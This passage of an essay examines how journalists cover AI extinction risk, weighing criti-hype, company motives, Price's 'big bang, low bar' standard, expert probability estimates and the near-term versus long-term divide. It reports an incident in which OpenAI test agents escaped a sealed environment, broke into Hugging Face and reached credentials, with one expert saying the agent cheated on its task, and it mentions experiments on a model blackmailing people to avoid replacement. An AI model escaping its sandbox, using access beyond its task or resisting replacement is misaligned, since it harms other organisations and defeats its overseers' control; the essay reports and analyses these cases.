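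Ball thought Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, and he criticized the interviewers instead. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, Coxon pointed to the recent hacking by an OpenAI model. Ball thought the interviewer should have asked whether that was all he had. He also complained that nobody seemed curious how Hubinger had arrived at his number.

In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, the technology writer Karl Bode (2026) blamed the panic on media companies that depend on advertising. He thought they had missed a deadlier problem, the collapse of American regulators. Yet he accepted that criminals could use AI agents to develop biological weapons or disable a power grid, and that automated hacking had become alarmingly fast. He rejected the idea that software was about to gain "full human-level awareness" and kill everyone. The usual argument for extinction risk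 doesn't require awareness, only a very capable system with the wrong goal, so Bode was partly attacking a claim that few researchers make.

Critics in 2023 could contrast real harms with imaginary ones, but the July hacking had actually happened, and these essays argue instead about who was to blame. OpenAI had been testing models in a sealed environment when the models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ball objected to reports that a model had "gone rogue", because the phrase moves responsibility from the company to its product. He cited Melanie Mitchell's explanation that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left a route to the internet. Her account explains how the models got out but not why they went on to attack another company, which is what worries people who fear loss of control. A reporter could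 cover both questions.

The warnings had also gained supporters with no obvious reason to help the industry. Senator Bernie Sanders, a persistent opponent of technology billionaires, told the BBC that people would have to be foolish to ignore the warnings, a remark that Ball himself criticised.

### What companies might gain

Critics say that doomsday coverage gives AI companies prestige, which helps them attract investment. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* summed up OpenAI's approach in 2023 as "The paranoia is the marketing". The reasoning is that a product capable of ending civilisation must be extraordinarily powerful. Mulgan (2026) argues in *The AI distraction machine* that AI's leading figures have to stress its power to transform the world in order to raise capital.

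The third is favourable regulation. In 2023 The Nation accused Altman of proposing a system in which only companies rich enough to invest in safety could develop AI, which would protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. He had threatened to withdraw OpenAI from the European Union over its planned rules. Mulgan adds that companies nearly always offer safety research as a substitute for legislation. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) considers the industry's influence over its own regulation a more immediate danger than the machines.

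The evidence that companies have obtained these benefits is weaker. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase. They think it more likely that ChatGPT both attracted the investors and alarmed the researchers. Lennard acknowledges that AI shares fell during the wave of warnings in September 2026.

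Critics say that extinction talk weakens the case for regulation, and also that it leads to regulation that favours large companies. Each could happen in a different place, but someone who holds both views can count almost any outcome as confirmation. A clearer test came in California in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models and signed several on deepfakes. The distraction hypothesis would predict the reverse.

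Companies' interests also differ. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, made the distraction argument, saying that current problems deserved full attention and that predictions about future AI were speculative. Meta was building advanced AI and could benefit if lawmakers ignored extinction risk. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products.

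### Criticism that repeats the hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the term "criti-hype" in 2021. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that cannot do what its sellers claim, uses the term for criticism that "both needs and feeds the hype" about a technology. For example, if a company advertises software that can persuade anyone of anything, a critic who warns that it will destroy democracy attacks the company but also repeats its claim about what the software can do.

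Vinsel used the term "criti-hype" for the work of critics, but Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, extends it to companies' warnings about their own products, which he calls "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism". The term can apply equally to warnings about present harms. According to *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, early drafts of the European Union's AI Act treated software that claims to read emotions as a tool for manipulating whole populations. Campaigners got legislators to focus instead on the harm the software was actually doing.

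The label "criti-hype" fits a warning only if the technology cannot do what the critic fears. Using the label doesn't show this, so that claim needs separate evidence.

### Whether companies act on their warnings

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that if executives believed what they signed in 2023, they should "immediately shut down their data centres" and hand everything over to governments. This test is demanding, because an executive who expected less careful rivals to carry on could sincerely fear the technology and keep building it, although that belief is also very convenient for the executive.

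Opponents of the company-interest argument also cite executives' conduct. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) notes that Musk gave $10 million to research on keeping AI beneficial two years before critics first accused him of raising fears to win the AI race. The donation makes it less likely that he invented the concern for commercial reasons, but it is little evidence of other executives' motives or his own later ones.

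By late September 2026, Bode had concluded in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* that the calls for a slowdown were empty and that nobody was "actually 'pacing the frontier'". That was no longer accurate after 30 November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also would not make new frontier models generally available until it had better filters against misuse.

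His scepticism about the scale of any slowdown was better supported. In December the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and the decision does not bind its competitors.

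The estimate is a good reason not to report the delay as a major slowdown. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's sincerity, because a worried company acting alone might achieve no more than one seeking good publicity. If Anthropic supported binding rules that would cost it money and also slow its rivals, that would be better evidence of whether it is sincere.

### What a motive can show

A company can benefit from saying something true. A manufacturer of smoke alarms profits when people fear house fires, but houses do burn down. What a motive affects is how much a reader should learn from the company's statement:

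odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not).

If a reader starts with even odds that the danger is real, and the company would issue a warning 80% of the time whether or not it is, the warning is not evidence either way and the odds stay even. If the company would issue one 80% of the time when the danger is real and 40% of the time when it is not, a warning raises the odds to two to one. A warning would count against the danger only if the company were more likely to give it when the danger was not real. Price accordingly treats attacks on motives as irrelevant unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. The same applies to Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

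The company-interest argument is still a reason to seek independent support for an executive's warning. Some of that support comes from people with less to gain, including academics who signed the 2023 statement and Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google that year to speak freely. Critics need a different objection to these people's warnings, and Ball offers one in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He complains that journalists assume the people who build AI must know best about its dangers. Skill at building a system does not make someone an authority on how societies would respond to it.

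A motive also gives reporters a reason to examine the proposed remedy separately from the danger. Altman could be right that advanced AI is dangerous and still propose a licensing system that mainly protects OpenAI. Lennard's version of the argument avoids the question of sincerity, but it then depends heavily on the third premise. Talk of extinction may be convenient for executives, but it distracts from present harms only if it makes people pay less attention to them.

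## The view that coverage dismisses catastrophic risk too easily

Other critics make the opposite complaint, that journalists and editors dismiss extinction risk without first establishing that it is small enough to ignore. Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gives the fullest version of this argument. His principle is that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thought the principle needed a slogan as familiar to science journalists as "Correlation is not causation", and suggested "Big bang, low bar".

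### Who has to prove what

Price borrows part of his reasoning from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compared hospitals with courts. Emergency doctors test many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one person with a heart attack is much worse than running an unnecessary test. Criminal courts accept some mistaken acquittals to avoid convicting innocent people, so the prosecution has to prove its case. Wrongly dismissing a real danger from AI could kill everyone, so Price concludes that the burden of proof falls on those who would dismiss the risk.

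The hospital comparison works best for precautions that are easy to take. A doctor needs much stronger evidence to operate on a heart than to test it, and a low standard of evidence likewise supports studying extinction risk more readily than halting AI development. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy asks for more than study. He wants developers to establish that their technology is safe when they release it and for as long as it operates.

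Price's cautionary example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986 engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching after a freezing night. A NASA manager asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, the seals failed, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100.

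Price admits the engineers' expertise was unusually clear-cut, because they had designed the part that failed. He also wrote in 2024 that human-level AI was "not launching tomorrow". That difference has shrunk. According to Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, the AI researcher Price cites most prominently, now thinks AI has crossed a threshold beyond which people could lose control.

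### The aviation standard

Price uses commercial aviation to show how low the acceptable level of risk should be. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day, or 36.5 million a year. If three flights a year end in serious accidents, the rate is about one in 12 million, which Price rounds to one in 10 million. He calls this a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. It is an upper bound because a plane crash kills a few hundred people at most, while extinction would kill eight billion.

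Most published estimates for AI are far higher. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade one another. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report the results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

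| Estimate | Probability | Multiple of one in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management's target for a shuttle launch | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| NASA engineers' estimate for a shuttle launch | about 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| Superforecasters, extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 38,000 |
| AI experts, extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, extinction from AI within a decade | over 10% | over 1,000,000 |

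The table's figures are not directly comparable, because the aviation figure is for a single flight and the AI estimates cover a decade or most of a century. Spreading the superforecasters' 0.38% evenly over 78 years gives about one chance in 20,000 per year, which is still some 500 times the aviation figure. Airlines also achieved the one-in-10-million record by investigating dangers, and they do not stop investigating once a risk is that low. But the calculation shows that a sceptic needs more than ordinary confidence to meet Price's standard, since even a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction is 10,000 times above it.

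A person can accept this reasoning without being especially frightened. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried to be. He notes that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation.

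### Two charges against *Nature*

Price mainly criticizes the June 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday. He first argues that the editors lacked the expertise to dismiss the risk. Russell and many other leading scientists had raised it, and the editors had no comparable group of experts to support the opposite view, let alone with the certainty that so large a danger requires. Price says he is not taking a side on how big the risk is.

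The editors had spoken to academics who shared their view, and Price accepts that some of these sceptics are major figures in the field. The editorial contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with discussion of "actual risks", which suggests that the editors did not consider extinction an actual risk, although it could also be read as a plea about priorities that takes no position on how likely extinction is. *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, likewise complained that the editors had dismissed the concern "pretty summarily, without engagement".

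*Nature* had been more careful seven years earlier. An American think tank had given Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking a mock "Luddite award" for their warnings about AI, and BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?* describes the journal's scathing reply, a 2016 editorial. Ethical Psychology's *Anticipating artificial intelligence* (2016) excerpts the editorial, in which the editors wrote that the scenario of machines improving themselves beyond human control "cannot be discounted". They then turned to more immediate risks, stressing present harms without dismissing the larger danger. AI became much more capable between the two editorials, which makes the later editorial's confidence harder to justify.

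The second charge is that the editors attacked motives by comparing talk of extinction to a magician's trick that benefits technology companies. Price treats motives as relevant only when they affect credibility, so this charge is more convincing in defense of academics such as Russell than in defense of executives.

*Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), an earlier version of the argument, called the dismissal of catastrophic risk "inappropriate and irresponsible" and urged *Nature* to reconsider. The journal later printed a letter from Price and Connelly arguing that AI governance must also deal with long-term risks.

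### The students at Stanford

Price's second example, *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), appeared in the *Washington Post* about a week after the editorial. The reporter, Nitasha Tiku, described a Stanford class on preventing human extinction. Paul Edwards, who helped develop the class, had expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons. He found that some were more interested in the possibility that AI could become as smart as humans and destroy them, which Tiku called "a purely hypothetical risk".

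Much of the article is about money. Open Philanthropy, a foundation started by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had spent almost half a billion dollars on recruiting and training people to work on the problem. Its fellowship paid some student leaders as much as $80,000 a year. The funding was worth reporting because it can influence what students choose to study, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. The article's most direct answer to that question came from Edwards. Asked whether AI could take over all the computers necessary to end humanity, he said "Not happening", because too many people would be in the loop for the next 20 or 30 years. This is one scholar's forecast and, though confident, it falls well short of Price's standard.

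Tiku was fairer than the phrases Price quotes suggest. She included Open Philanthropy's reply that racist algorithms and rogue AI both come from systems that do not behave as their programmers intended. She also reported that ChatGPT had convinced Edwards that there should be room to think about AI safety. Steve Luby, who taught the class with him, said nobody needed to "drink the EA [effective altruism] Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns. But that part of the article was headed "The 'EA Kool-Aid'", which mocked the worried people Luby was defending.

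### The language of dismissal

Writers can dismiss a risk without an argument by calling it "science fiction", which implies that the danger is unreal because it resembles a film. Mittelstadt and Wachter contrasted harms that are "real and here now" with those of "a science fiction future". But a resemblance to fiction is not evidence either way, since novelists wrote about trips to the Moon long before anyone made one. The label would be fair if the danger depended on something found only in films, such as a computer that becomes conscious and hates people. In Tiku's own account of the theory, however, the AI need not be sentient and might destroy humanity while pursuing a goal as dull as making paper clips. *The Economist* wrote in 2015 that dismissing such fears as science fiction "seems like self-deception", in a passage that appears in The Stream's *The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence*.

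Calling a belief a "religion" implies that people hold it on faith and that no evidence would change their minds. Tiku attributed the comparison to unnamed critics, but the investor Marc Andreessen has given reasons for it, which *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down into premises. He holds that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation, and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. He also assumes, without saying so, that claims about AI destroying humanity are extraordinary. That premise needs defending, because it decides who has the burden of proof. Andreessen has a point about testing extinction itself, since nobody would be left to report the result. But researchers can test steps towards it, as they did in the blackmail experiments, which examined whether a model would harm people to avoid being replaced.

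People who are less worried can be stubborn too. The 2022 tournament's organisers reported that "few minds were changed", even though they had offered money for persuading others.

"Fearmongering" implies that the speaker wants to frighten people and that the danger is smaller than they say. An honest warning about a serious danger is frightening too, so the word is justified only once someone has shown the danger is exaggerated. "Hypothetical" is accurate but applies to every disaster that has not happened yet. Open Philanthropy's spokesman pointed out that people also regarded pandemics as theoretical until the coronavirus arrived.

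Headlines and placement can have a similar effect. WBHM's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* is worded like a street preacher's warning. *MIT Technology Review* published interviews with Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and other worried researchers in a package called "Hype Correction", as the interviewer mentions in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

Ball instead wrote in October 2026 that the real counter-argument concerns "the framing" and not the probabilities. Price's principle rules out that reply because, even if the AI industry shaped how people talk about extinction, somebody still has to show that the probability is negligible.

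### The case for covering both

Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an essay for *Time*, reject the choice between present harms and future catastrophes as a "false dichotomy". Brauner and Chan were both doctoral researchers who had helped to collect signatures for the 2023 statement on extinction. They argue that the two kinds of risk share root causes, one of which is that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended. Developers of one health-care AI system wanted it to allocate care by need, but it used past spending as a measure of need. Less money had gone to Black patients, so the system discriminated against them.

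Another shared cause is pressure to release systems quickly, with little accountability when they fail. Microsoft rushed out a chatbot that threatened its users. The Dutch tax authority, seeking efficiency, used AI risk profiles and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. Brauner and Chan propose four remedies for both kinds of risk: public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more money for research on safety and social effects.

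The shared cause is looser than Brauner and Chan suggest. Developers can repair the health-care system by choosing a better measure of need, without the resistance that people fear from advanced AI. Brauner and Chan acknowledge that the two kinds of work sometimes differ. Their argument is strongest for institutions such as auditors, who could check the same system for racial bias and for attempts to escape human control.

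### Guesses and tiny probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor object that estimates of the probability of extinction by AI have no evidence behind them. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids using physics and data on thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable model of technological progress. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, also acknowledges that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom).

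Track records don't help much in judging forecasts of very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. For the first to have a 95% chance of outscoring the second, each would need to make about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

Price replies that the difference from *Challenger* is one of degree, since NASA had no large statistical trials either, and that people must often act on imprecise expert judgement because doing nothing is also a choice. The comparison gives AI forecasters too much credit, because Thiokol's engineers had data on the seals that worried them. A better reply is that ignorance does not make a risk small, so someone who considers every estimate worthless cannot know that the risk is below one in 10 million. Aryeh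 Englander, a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, asked them there whether uncertainty didn't count against low estimates as much as high ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is stronger against restrictive laws. They accept forecasting as an academic activity, but they think a government needs more than a guess to justify restricting, say, the open release of AI models. The low bar is for deciding when to investigate a risk, which is a much smaller commitment.

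A second objection is that the principle would forbid almost anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky coined in 2007. In a later version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks for his victim's wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However unlikely the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet seem worthwhile. Similarly, anyone could block a technology by claiming that it might destroy the world. If the aviation standard were adjusted for the number of lives at stake, so that AI could cause no more expected deaths than one flight with 200 people on board, the risk of it causing human extinction would have to be below one in 400 trillion, and no test could establish that.

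Price considers this a reasonable worry in general, but says it hardly applies to AI because the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". That reply relies on estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. If those estimates are guesses, Price has to appeal to the reasoning and experiments behind them, which a mugger could not offer. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that even Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar whose work critics of AI regulation often cite, accepts "a large margin of safety" when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can determine its probability.

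### Divided experts

Researchers' estimates of the risk in the largest surveys range from 0% to 100%. Price regards this disagreement as a reason to take the risk seriously, and a simple calculation supports this view. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 99% chance that the experts who put the risk at zero are right, and a 1% chance that those who put it at 5% are right. The reader's own estimate should then be 0.05%, which is 5,000 times the aviation figure. The reader would need to be more than 99.9998% confident in the first group for their estimate to fall below the aviation figure.

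This also means that a few alarmed experts can keep almost any risk above the bar, so it matters who counts as an expert. Price advises listening to experts "insofar as you can tell who they are", but that gives little help to a reporter on a deadline. Agreement among AI systems can't settle the matter either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models a survey question about extinction or similar disempowerment, and 90% of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models probably learned from much of the same writing, so their estimates are far from independent.

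Journalists can at least avoid inventing a consensus. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni published an article about a survey he had run, with a subtitle saying that few of "the people who should really know" considered AI a threat to humanity. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review, Allan Dafoe and Russell pointed out that the survey had only asked when superintelligence would arrive.

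### How much coverage a serious risk deserves

Someone can accept Price's principle and still want less coverage of extinction. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* accepted that recent progress might have made a rogue AI more likely, but argued that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent, including people using AI recklessly or maliciously. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) similarly recommends that policymakers understand the existential threat but spend most of their time on more urgent risks. Neither position conflicts with the low bar, which determines which risks people may ignore but does not rank the rest.

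Price and Connelly first answered that critics "absurdly" assumed nobody could worry about two things at once. In a later version, Price drops the word and admits that limited time and money force choices. He recommends studying both kinds of risk together to avoid inefficient specialisation, but he does not say how a newspaper should divide its coverage between them.

The quality of the coverage matters as well as the amount. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said that AI developers believe the technology "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026) thinks this warning deserves examination but objects to repeating it as a date. Anyone who forecasts extinction by 2030 has to explain how dangerous systems would appear, get past safeguards and kill everyone in time. An article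 that examined those steps would do more to meet Price's standard than a dozen articles that repeated the deadline.

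## The view that the two-camp story is itself the error

Critics disagree about whether journalists should write fewer stories about extinction or take it more seriously, but other researchers think it is a mistake to divide people into two sides at all. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) wrote that AI experts had split into "presentist" and "futurist" factions, and that their dispute was not the best focus of attention. Viktoriya Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, argued in an article republished by the Future of Life Institute (2018) that people who care about the safety of current and future systems are "natural allies". She did not want arguments over whose issue mattered more to derail the discussion.

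Supporters of this view argue that the usual labels describe researchers' disagreements badly and that the press makes those disagreements worse by repeating the labels. They have much better evidence for the first claim.

### Four dimensions

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, looked at how researchers had defined "near-term" and "long-term" AI issues. They found that the two terms bundle together four dimensions:

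- Capabilities: whether a problem comes from current AI systems or from much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether the consequences for society are immediate or reach far into the future.
- Certainty: whether researchers understand the problem fairly well or have to speculate about it.
- Extremity: whether a researcher considers harms of every size or gives priority to the very largest.

Each dimension is a matter of degree. Capabilities and impacts both concern time, while certainty and extremity are closer to the reasons people give for choosing one problem over another. Definitions often switch between the dimensions. A 2017 career guide by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, for example, defined near-term issues by when they arise (society is "grappling with" them today) and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is.

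Such definitions make it easy to overlook the lasting effects of current systems, such as a rise in inequality that later generations cannot reverse. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected both these effects and how AI might affect particular industries over the next five or ten years. They acknowledged that most of their own work was in this neglected area.

The table places three issues on the four dimensions. One is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

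| Dimension | Biased ranking of job applicants | Break-in at Hugging Face | Extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current systems, some of them simple | Current systems, including an unreleased model | Usually systems far more capable than people |
| Impacts | Immediate, though a lost job can affect someone for years | Immediate | Permanent, at a disputed date |
| Certainty | Well documented | It happened, but outsiders lack details of how the test failed | Speculative, with wide disagreement among experts |
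| Extremity | Serious for each person, and possibly affecting many | Limited damage | As large as a harm can be |

The break-in resembles biased hiring in most of these respects. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the intruder reached several credentials and some internal datasets, and that Hugging Face found no sign of changes to its public models. Yet an AI system had acted against another company in a way its developer never intended, and people usually call that kind of problem long-term. A reporter who uses "near-term" for present harms and "long-term" for loss of control cannot classify a loss of control that has already happened.

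This does not show that extinction is likely. Experts who agreed on the basic facts of the break-in still disagreed about what it meant. *Scientific American* published two articles about it on the same day. In one, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, Cameron (2026) wrote that the agent "ran amok". In the other, by Stokel-Walker, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward rejected that description, saying the agent had been given a task and had cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, without implying malicious goals.

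"Long-term" has also become a poor label for extinction risk. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, proposed dropping it because many forecasts of the decisive breakthrough had shortened from decades to less than ten years. Evan Hubinger's estimate, for example, covers only the next decade.

Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers would still disagree even with better labels. They suspect that a central cause of the divide is the choice between problems that are extreme and problems that are certain, since problems that could be extreme tend to be uncertain. The computer scientist Andrew Ng defended choosing the certain ones by comparing worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has yet set foot. Researchers also disagree about how fast AI will improve, and about whether people alive today, or the worst off, have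 a special claim on their help.

Better labels can show people which of these disagreements they are having. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of Oren Etzioni's survey article, which he aimed at Nick Bostrom's warnings. Bostrom's case did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon, and Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two men really disagreed about whether work on the problem today was important and likely to succeed.

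### The stereotypes and the people

Bristow and colleagues describe two stereotypes to challenge them. The stereotypical AI ethicist thinks that AI's problems have social causes, that the recent excitement about AI is hype, and that developers could prevent much of the harm if they chose to. The stereotypical AI safety researcher thinks that the problems are technical, that the excitement is justified, and that competition between companies and countries limits each developer's control over the outcome.

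The names of the two communities reinforce the stereotypes. Using "safety" only for extinction implies that a biased policing system is not a safety problem for the people it misidentifies. Using "ethics" for only one side is also misleading, since longtermism is a position in moral philosophy. Bristow and colleagues add that "short-term" can make people sound short-sighted, while people who call their own concerns "long-term" may sound self-congratulatory.

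Some of the differences between the two camps are real. Bristow and colleagues think the most basic one may be over how likely people are to build AI agents they cannot control. The AI safety community generally expects this to become possible if the technology keeps improving, while AI ethicists generally consider the chance negligible or zero for the foreseeable future. Many other disputes follow from this one, including how to divide funding and whether the other side is arguing in good faith.

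The two communities also tend to have different values. Most AI safety research aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while AI ethics prioritizes people who are already most disadvantaged. Two researchers could therefore agree that the chance of extinction was 1% and still disagree about how to spend the next million dollars.

According to Bristow and colleagues, both communities doubt that technology companies usually take their responsibilities seriously, support many of the same regulations, and fear that flaws built into AI systems now will be harder to remove later.

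Many people belong to neither camp. Effective accelerationists want AI to develop faster, and open-source developers want anyone to be able to use and modify powerful models. People in poorer countries may care more about fair access to AI. Bristow and colleagues also cite the economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen as people whose mix of opinions fits neither stereotype. When they wrote, opinion didn't divide by political party either, since people on both the left and the right took uncontrollable AI seriously.

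Leaving out the accelerationists is particularly misleading. Häggström calls them a third pole and says nobody can fully understand the tension between the other two without them. A reader who knows only about the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety could easily miss that both communities have opponents who want less regulation of any kind.

### How a false story could come true

Bristow and colleagues write that both traditional and social media overstate the conflict, and warn researchers not to let the stereotypes become "a self-fulfilling prophecy". This would happen through sorting, in which researchers' opinions on whether governments should act on extinction risk become correlated with their opinions on whether governments should act on biased systems.

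| What the researcher wants governments to act on | Before sorting | After sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 25 | 10 |
| Extinction risk only | 25 | 40 |
| Biased systems only | 25 | 40 |
| Neither | 25 | 10 |

At first, a researcher's answer to one question doesn't predict their answer to the other. A reporter looking for a disagreement calls someone who cares only about extinction and someone who cares only about bias. The resulting story describes 50 of the researchers accurately and leaves out the other 50.

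Researchers also read the two-camp story, and they start to assume that a colleague who mentions extinction doesn't care about bias. Someone who cares about both meets suspicion from each group and stops mentioning one of the concerns. Others who care about both then hear nobody else say so and keep quiet too, which social scientists call pluralistic ignorance. New students see two groups and join one, and over time some people adopt the opinions of their colleagues.

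After sorting, 50 researchers still want action on extinction risk and 50 still want action on bias, but only 10 want action on both, down from 25. The reporter's story now describes 80 of the 100 researchers, up from 50, partly because people believed it.

The example shows how this could happen but not that it has happened. Bristow and colleagues call sorting a risk factor for destructive conflict, but the three studies they cite for this are about civil wars. Researchers who compete for grants and conference places may behave very differently from armed groups.

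A closer precedent comes from nanotechnology. In 2003 *Chemical & Engineering News* published a debate between Eric Drexler, who had popularised the idea of machines that build things atom by atom, and Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who thought such machines were impossible. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, studied the debate as a product of "para-scientific media", publications that sit between formal scientific journals and public forums. They concluded that these media had created a "polarizing controversy that attracted audiences and influenced policy and scientific research agendas" (quoted in Stix and Maas, 2021, *Bridging the Gap*).

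Stix and Maas fear the same for AI, and say that a perceived division can become real even if it began with "undue simplification by popular-scientific media". The nanotechnology case makes this more believable, because it involved a magazine that scientists read and a dispute between scientists. But it is only one case, and Drexler and Smalley already disagreed about whether the machines were possible. Nobody can observe how the field would have developed if the magazine had not published their debate.

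### Agreeing on what to do

The proposed remedies mostly ask researchers to cooperate without first settling who is right. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argue that people worried about the distant future have good reasons to care about the present, because research directions and policies chosen now could greatly affect what happens later. Social scientists call this path dependence. For example, if courts let companies keep the workings of their hiring software secret today, inspectors may have more trouble getting access to much more powerful systems in ten years. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh think researchers who study immediate problems could also benefit from the other group's forecasting and contingency planning.

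Path dependence is a limited basis for an alliance. It gives someone worried about extinction a reason to support rules on present harms when those rules set a useful precedent. But an AI ethicist may want compensation for people whom an old system has already treated unfairly, and path dependence gives the person worried about extinction no reason to care about that.

Stix and Maas borrow an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Such agreements helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. They are most useful when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon. Stix and Maas suggest that the two communities could work together on military AI, disinformation and the publication of research that criminals might misuse. Both might also support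 limits on surveillance, one to protect people's privacy today and the other to stop a future government from using AI to lock in its values permanently.

Stix and Maas find some encouragement in history. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to set shared standards for research that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s stayed largely in agreement on concrete policy goals, and helped prepare the way for a 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. However, Stix and Maas chose successful examples and do not compare them with united communities that failed to influence policy.

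They acknowledge drawbacks to their proposal. An agreement that avoids the reasons for a policy may collapse when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out which cases it covers. It may also end a discussion that would have led both groups to prefer a different policy. The worst outcome would be an agreement on something as vague as "responsible AI", which would hide the disagreement without changing what any company does.

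Compulsory reporting of serious AI incidents would avoid that vagueness. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, called on companies to log cases of their agents misbehaving and to investigate the worst ones. The Decoder reports that METR would ideally like independent researchers to investigate. A government could extend this to present harms by requiring companies to report wrongful arrests and discriminatory decisions as well as escapes from testing, and by giving one public body the power to inspect their records.

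AI ethicists could support such a law because it would show who had been harmed and which company was responsible. AI safety researchers could support it because small failures of control may be early signs of larger ones. Neither group would have to accept the other's predictions. They would probably argue over which incidents count as serious and which to investigate first, since it is hard to compare an AI system that escapes control but hurts nobody with a thousand unfair loan refusals.

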